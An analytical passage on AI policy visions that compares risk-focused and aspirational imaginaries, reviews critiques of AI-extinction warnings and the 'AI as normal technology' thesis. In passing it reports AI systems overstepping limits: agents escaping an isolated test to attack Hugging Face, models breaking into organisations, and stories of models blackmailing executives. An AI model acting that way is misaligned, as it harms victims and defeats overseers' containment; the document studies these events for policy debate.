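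China may not have arrived at this fear independently of AI developers. It signed the Bletchley Declaration in November 2023. In March 2024, prominent Chinese and Western scientists met in Beijing for the International Dialogues on AI Safety and proposed red lines for AI, including unauthorised self-copying and the pursuit of power. The framework listed both dangers six months later. The similarity suggests that the community's ideas reached Chinese officials through scientists, although the officials could also have taken them from published research. In either case, the state fitted the warning into an existing plan and kept its own vocabulary.

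### Who gains from the alarm?

Wakefield, a geographer, thinks that talk of catastrophe gives power to the people who claim they can prevent it. In her account, "frontier model" simply meant an advanced system until around 2023, when companies and governments began using it to mean something dangerous. Since then, repeated stories about models that blackmail executives or help to make weapons have led the public to see such models as a kind of atomic bomb, which only AI companies and safety organisations have the expertise to manage. She compares this with climate politics, where she believes warnings about thresholds justified a large system of experts and funding. As a result, she thinks, outsiders lose the freedom to experiment.

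Her history of the term is sound, and the accord gives her argument some support. Companies will write the standards and, as far as the text shows, hire their own auditors. The report summarised by IANS concludes that Washington will depend on the companies' assurances until it can assess advanced systems itself. This slightly overstates the dependence, because the government has a testing centre and asked in June for early access to models. But the accord gives neither officials nor the centre a role in the audits.

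Wakefield's claim that Anthropic deals in imagined catastrophes looks weak, because on the day her essay appeared, Anthropic admitted that its models had broken into three organisations. She accepts that some risks are real, and a real attack can still serve someone's interests. But a company gains little authority by announcing that it has lost control of its product, and the restrictions of that summer also cost the companies sales.

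The companies answer that they are asking for limits on themselves. The signatories of the employees' letter want governments to develop the tools for slowing the industry down, and say that no company or country can do this alone. Anthropic responded to the charge that alarm is a way of shutting out smaller rivals by saying that it "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models", as Willison quotes it. Anyone can download and alter these models, which Wakefield wants to protect. In the same statement, however, Anthropic called for a crackdown on "industrial-scale distillation", the training of models on other models' answers. Such a crackdown would protect Anthropic's business as well as its safeguards.

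Critics have a stronger case against coordinated pacing than against the warnings. If the leading companies slowed down together under an antitrust exemption, each could keep its position while spending less to defend it. A newcomer would have to accept a pace set by the companies it was trying to overtake. The employees' letter partly avoids this problem by assigning the coordination to governments, whereas Amodei's second proposal relies on the companies. Trump's accord grants the companies no antitrust exemption, sets no limit on their speed, and lets them choose their inspectors.

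## How risk-focused and aspirational visions differ

Governments usually use both hopeful and fearful visions of AI, but for different purposes, and different people gain from each. On 29 September 2026, for example, President Trump signed both an order that praised the "limitless opportunities" of AI and an accord on keeping it under control.

### Can a feared future be an imaginary?

Jasanoff used the term "sociotechnical imaginary" less strictly than she defined it. Her 2015 definition refers to "visions of desirable futures", which, read literally, would exclude the AI safety community's best-known idea, that advanced AI could cause human extinction. But in the same chapter she observed that hopes for a technology go together with shared fears, both of the harm it might do and of the harm of failing to innovate. The American nuclear imaginary that she and Kim had described also centred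 on a fear, that the atom might escape control, and its desirable part was a state that could contain it.

A feared future can therefore belong to an imaginary if it includes a picture of a social order that keeps the danger away. Officials can found institutions for such an order, but not on the basis of a prediction of doom alone. The one-sentence extinction statement of May 2023 described no such order. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated its warning to the European Parliament that September, as Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) recount. She filled this gap in the same speech by proposing an international panel of AI experts like the one for climate change. British ministers added a testing institute.

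Sociologists of expectations have also paid more attention to hope than to fear. Richard Tutton tried to correct this in *Promising Pessimism* (2011), a study of the "futures to be avoided" in biotechnology. Biotechnology companies tell investors about both possible cures and the many ways the business could fail. Since 1995, American securities law has encouraged such warnings by protecting companies that include meaningful ones from some lawsuits over failed forecasts. The warnings therefore support the companies' promises by making them legally safer to make.

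Warnings about superintelligence are only partly comparable to a biotechnology company's disclosures, which cover risks to money that investors chose to put at risk. The dangers described in the AI warnings would fall on people who never bought shares, and disclosing those dangers does not protect them.

### Three manifestos and 81 papers

In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) compared three manifestos: *The Problem* by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Marc Andreessen's *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, and the research philosophy of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which Timnit Gebru founded. They examined each text's picture of the future, its values and its winners and losers, its view of science, and its view of how much people could still change.

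MIRI expects misaligned superintelligence to disempower or kill everyone, and wants an international "off switch" for its development. Andreessen expects unlimited growth and believes more technology can solve any material problem. DAIR wants communities affected by technology to help design research and be paid for it. It also wants people to be free to refuse a harmful system that engineers could build.

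Oldenburg and Papyshev conclude that all three are deterministic, because each group treats the future as fixed unless people adopt its remedy. This stretches the word, since a doctor who says that a patient will die without an operation is not a determinist. The label fits Andreessen best, because he treats markets and technology as the only route to prosperity, and DAIR worst. Oldenburg and Papyshev acknowledge that DAIR explicitly rejects determinism.

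The researchers also read only one text per group, and manifestos are usually starker than their supporters' views. The researchers describe official policies that resemble the manifestos but say they did not study how such ideas reach policymakers. The resemblance is sometimes weak. For example, they treat the American compute threshold as a sign of determinism, although even defenders of such thresholds call compute a crude measure.

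Jascha Bareis and Katzenbach had earlier compared national AI strategies. Bareis later reviewed work on AI and existential risk with Clemens Ackerl and Reinhard Heil. In September 2024 they searched two scholarly databases, Scopus and Web of Science, and found 233 items. They removed 45 duplicates and then excluded items that did not focus on the subject, which left 81 papers. At least two of the three researchers read each one.

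Bareis and colleagues found bold claims with little support. Many of the papers linked loss of control to machines becoming conscious or autonomous, without showing how that would happen. Many also calculated dates and probabilities, and one argued that AI would permanently disempower humanity by 2100. Almost none discussed the chips, money or political conditions that such a future would require. One exception, a paper by David Thorstad, argued that growth in AI's abilities would run into physical limits and declining research productivity. Bareis and colleagues conclude that these futures are "wishful worries", David Brock's term for "problems that it would be nice to have", and that policymakers need not give them priority.

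The review is a fair criticism of the journals, but its conclusion about the risk itself does not follow. Weak papers in favour of a claim do not refute it, and Bostrom's argument does not depend on machines being conscious. As the three researchers acknowledge, much of this debate takes place in books, blogs and other publications without peer review, which their search left out. Some of that writing, including GovAI's work on compute, is almost entirely about material conditions. The review also gives few counts, so a reader cannot tell how many of the 81 papers have each fault.

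Its account of the politics is less reliable. It says Andreessen's and Peter Thiel's ties to Vice-President JD Vance helped bring existential risk into American policymaking. But Andreessen rejects warnings about that risk, and his firm opposed SB 1047, the bill most closely based on them.

### What each kind asks of the state

The table gives a case for each difference.

| | Risk-focused vision | Aspirational vision |
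|---|---|---|
| What the state should provide | Tests and limits. SB 1047 would have required audits and banned unreasonably risky releases. | Money, land and electricity. OpenAI asked for faster permits, loans and tax credits. |
| Who gains authority | People who can define and measure a danger, such as Jade Leung at Britain's institute. | People who build and invest, such as the executives who presented Stargate at the White House. |
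| What counts as success | The feared event does not happen. No epidemic followed the experiments discussed at Asilomar. | Something new exists or spreads. China wants AI agents and devices to pass 90 per cent penetration by 2030. |
| How failure shows | In an incident or a disaster, such as the attack on Hugging Face. A false alarm may never come to light. | In a product that is late or disappointing. Few biologists reused each other's BioBricks. |

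When people heed a warning, it becomes hard to tell whether the danger was real. After Asilomar, laboratories contained their experiments and no dangerous organism spread, either because containment worked or because the danger had been small. The National Institutes of Health dealt with this uncertainty by relaxing its rules in stages as experience accumulated. That method suits dangers that would first appear as small accidents, but it is much less suitable if, as MIRI believes, the first serious failure could leave no chance to recover.

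A broken promise is easier to see if it had a date and a clear meaning. Altman's forecast of superintelligence in "a few thousand days" gives no exact deadline. Trump's order goes further by defining existing AI as Super Intelligence, which makes the promise true on paper.

This difference gives ministers a reason to prefer promises, because they can open a data centre but have nothing to show for an accident that was prevented. Institutions founded on a warning therefore need other ways to show what they have achieved. Britain's institute reported that it had tested 16 models in its first year, which shows how much work it did but not how much danger it averted.

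Hopeful and fearful visions share many premises. Aschenbrenner, who argues for a race, and Kokotajlo, who warns of danger in *AI 2027*, both predict that computing power will keep making AI more capable, that AI systems will soon take over AI research, and that superintelligence will quickly follow. Amodei has written both a vision of abundance and a call to slow down. The visions differ on whether people can control advanced systems and who should build them. Evidence of rapid progress makes both kinds of vision more credible, so officials cannot use it to choose between them.

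### Are the warnings advertising?

In 2021 Lee Vinsel, a historian of technology, coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that takes a promoter's boasts at face value and turns them into warnings, which helps spread the boasts. Vinsel accused such critics mainly of carelessness, and a critic can engage in criti-hype without having anything to sell.

In *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) distinguishes "deep hype" from ordinary hype, which rises around a product and fades when the product disappoints. Deep hype promises to transform civilisation at some undefined time, so almost nobody can check it in the present. Belsunces Gonçalves argues that it thrives on nine kinds of uncertainty. Four concern what AGI means, what it would do, when it would arrive and what it would be worth. The other five concern its effects on governance, the economy, geopolitics,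 human survival and ethics. Fear and hope both keep investors interested and let executives pose as guardians of the future. Worldcoin, another of Altman's ventures, sells such protection directly by offering digital identity for a world changed by AI.

The view that warnings are advertising combines several claims, including that alarm makes a product look powerful. This is plausible, but investors who put up to $40 billion into OpenAI in 2025 had heard promises of abundance as well as warnings. Belsunces Gonçalves does not try to separate the effects of the two.

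Yudkowsky and Bostrom were warning about superintelligence before OpenAI existed, so the claim that companies invented the warnings to sell AI is wrong. Companies may still have found the existing warnings useful.

The claim about motive is easiest to test by looking at how the companies respond to bills. If the warnings were only for show, companies would admit the danger in principle but oppose rules that cost them money.

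- **OpenAI** fits this description fairly well. Altman asked for a licence in 2023 and rejected the idea two years later, while the company opposed SB 1047 and backed the liability shield in Illinois.
- **Anthropic** fits it only partly. It asked for a weaker SB 1047, but it opposed the Illinois shield, which would have protected it too, and Amodei opposed the ban on state AI laws.
- **Meta** does not fit, because its leaders did not sign the extinction statement. It opposed SB 1047 and refused to sign the EU code, so its position was at least consistent.

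Andreessen Horowitz is the hardest case for the theory that talk of extinction is good advertising for the AI industry. The firm profits when AI companies grow, so if the theory were right, it should have welcomed such talk. Instead, Andreessen's manifesto treats people who urge caution as enemies of progress, and the firm helped launch Leading the Future, the political committee that supports light regulation. Its partners evidently thought the warnings could lead to costly rules.

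Belsunces Gonçalves accounts for both Altman's request for regulation and Andreessen's hostility to it by treating them as two ways for the technology elite to keep control. This weakens the theory, because if support and opposition both confirm it, no vote or lobbying campaign could count against it. The account also places the pause letter six days after Altman's Senate testimony in May 2023. The letter came out in March, so other people had already made the danger a public issue when Altman testified.

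Advertising thus explains some of what OpenAI did between 2023 and 2025, but it explains the warnings as a whole poorly. Vinsel's stronger and more modest point is that a critic who repeats a company's timetable for superintelligence to condemn it may still persuade readers that the timetable is right.

### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

The second common charge is that talk of extinction draws attention away from biased software, surveillance and other harms that people already suffer. Bareis and his co-authors argue this on the grounds that politicians and the public have limited attention, but they did not measure where that attention went.

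Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether warnings of existential risk distract the public from AI's immediate harms in *Existential Risk Narratives about AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms* (2025). They ran three preregistered online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Participants saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society or emphasised its benefits, and then said how worried they were about different consequences of AI.

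Participants were much more concerned about immediate harms than about existential ones. Headlines about catastrophe made them more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms. This is good evidence against the simplest version of the claim, in which one fear drives out another. However, the experiments tested only a few headlines, and years of news coverage could have a different effect. It is also easier for people to worry about two risks than for a ministry to fund programmes on both, so the risks could still compete for government money.

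The evidence on governments is mixed. The British institute's decision in 2025 to stop focusing on bias is the clearest case of one kind of risk losing priority while another kept it, but extinction warnings were less prominent then than in 2023. In the EU, scholars of AI ethics supported the rules for general-purpose models, so support for one concern also helped the other.

The claim also assumes that laws on present harms would have been stronger if nobody had talked about extinction. But the largest threats to those laws came from people with aspirational visions. The proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws would have blocked rules on discrimination as well as catastrophe. Colorado weakened its AI law after xAI and the Trump administration sued. The EU postponed its rules on high-risk uses as part of a drive to lighten regulation. In these cases, the promise of growth weakened protections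 against present harm more than the fear of extinction did.

### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reject premises that the hopeful and fearful visions share. They published their essay *AI as Normal Technology* in April 2025, two weeks after *AI 2027*. They say that utopians and dystopians have a "common tendency to treat [AI] akin to a separate species" (quoted in Berkman Klein Center, *AI Normal Technology*, 2025). They expect AI to be more like electricity, which took decades to change almost everything.

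Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, divide the path from an invention to its effects on society into four stages:

1. Developers make a model more capable.
2. Companies turn the model into useful products.
3. People learn to use the products and change their habits.
4. Organisations and laws adapt.

Each stage has its own limits on how fast it can move, and a better model cannot remove most of them. American air traffic control still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the downsides of not modernising it are well known. The Knight First Amendment Institute's original essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, cites a review of about 50 uses of software to predict people's behaviour or outcomes, such as their risk of committing a crime. Most of them relied on simple statistical methods that were decades old.

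Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish having access to AI from using it. Almost a year after OpenAI released its first reasoning models, fewer than 1 per cent of ChatGPT users chose them on any given day. The share of American doctors who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11 per cent in 2023 to about 12 per cent in 2024. Both figures are old for such a fast-moving technology. They support the claim that use lagged behind capability in those years, but not a forecast of how long the lag will last.

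The two give governments different advice from that found in either kind of vision. They think benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, so officials should worry less about how fast models improve and more about where people use them. They recommend resilience, meaning the ability to absorb unexpected harm and adapt. They also argue that people can control AI without first working out how to give it the right goals, and that this "doesn't even seem particularly hard".

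This is a vision too, because Narayanan and Kapoor want it to change what people do now. They call it "as much a prescription as a prediction". Governments had similar ideas before the essay. Britain's 2023 white paper proposed regulating uses of AI rather than the technology itself, and China's AI Plus programme sets adoption targets without mentioning superintelligence.

Critics have attacked both the argument that AI is a normal technology and the name. *AI is not normal technology*, an essay on LessWrong, accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies. It partly agrees with the policy advice, but for the opposite reason, arguing that the West must strengthen its defences because AI is so unusual. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that machines able to replace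 people in much of their work would be too large a change to call "normal", even if they arrived gradually.

Jotwell, which publishes reviews of legal scholarship, praises the label as a possible slogan but expects people to misinterpret it. The review also points out that the argument for restraint does not apply to laws on present harms, such as deepfakes or lost jobs. A company could easily quote the title to oppose a rule even when the essay gives no reason to oppose it.

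The two sides disagree less about the short term. In *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (Kapoor, 2025), a joint statement by members of both camps, they agree that AI will work mostly as a normal tool until strong AGI appears, if it ever does. They expect AI to reach the top of existing benchmarks by 2028 but to keep failing at some routine real-world tasks through at least 2029. High benchmark scores alone therefore would not refute Narayanan and Kapoor's view.

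Some of the evidence from 2026 supports them. When Google claimed that a team of AI agents had built a whole operating system from a single prompt for about $900, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues questioned whether this meant that AI could build complex software cheaply. Programming is a demanding test of their theory because adoption has been fastest there, as Narayanan said in Mounk's interview *Arvind Narayanan*. The report that AI did 90 per cent of the programming for Anthropic's products shows how fast one task can change, but not that AI had taken over the rest of an engineer's job or that less enthusiastic companies had changed as much.

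The attack on Hugging Face is harder for Narayanan and Kapoor to explain. OpenAI had not deployed the agents that carried it out and was running them in a test that was supposed to be isolated. The harm therefore arose during development, the stage they had thought less worrying. They could answer that OpenAI had built a poor barrier, which engineers can improve. But if containing AI is not particularly hard, one of the world's leading developers should have managed it.

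The argument about slow adoption also applies less well to cyberattacks. A hospital takes years to adopt a new system because it needs reliability, training and legal approval, but an attacker needs none of these and can fail many times before succeeding once. The websites that went offline when AI models found the flaws in PHP were affected whether or not their owners used AI. Slow adoption may therefore delay the benefits of AI more than some of its dangers. This would strengthen the case for the resilience that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend, but weaken their advice to worry less about the speed of progress.

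The sharpest disagreement is about AI that improves itself. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor thought that developers were nowhere close to building it, and that external limits would prevent it from leading to superintelligence even if they did. They conceded that self-improving AI would make their thesis more likely to be wrong. Less than a year later, more than a thousand employees of AI companies warned in a letter that their employers might be close to automating AI research. The employees know the work better than outsiders do, but they did not demonstrate in their letter that automation was close. Even if they are right, Narayanan and Kapoor could still be right that hospitals, courts and power grids will change slowly.
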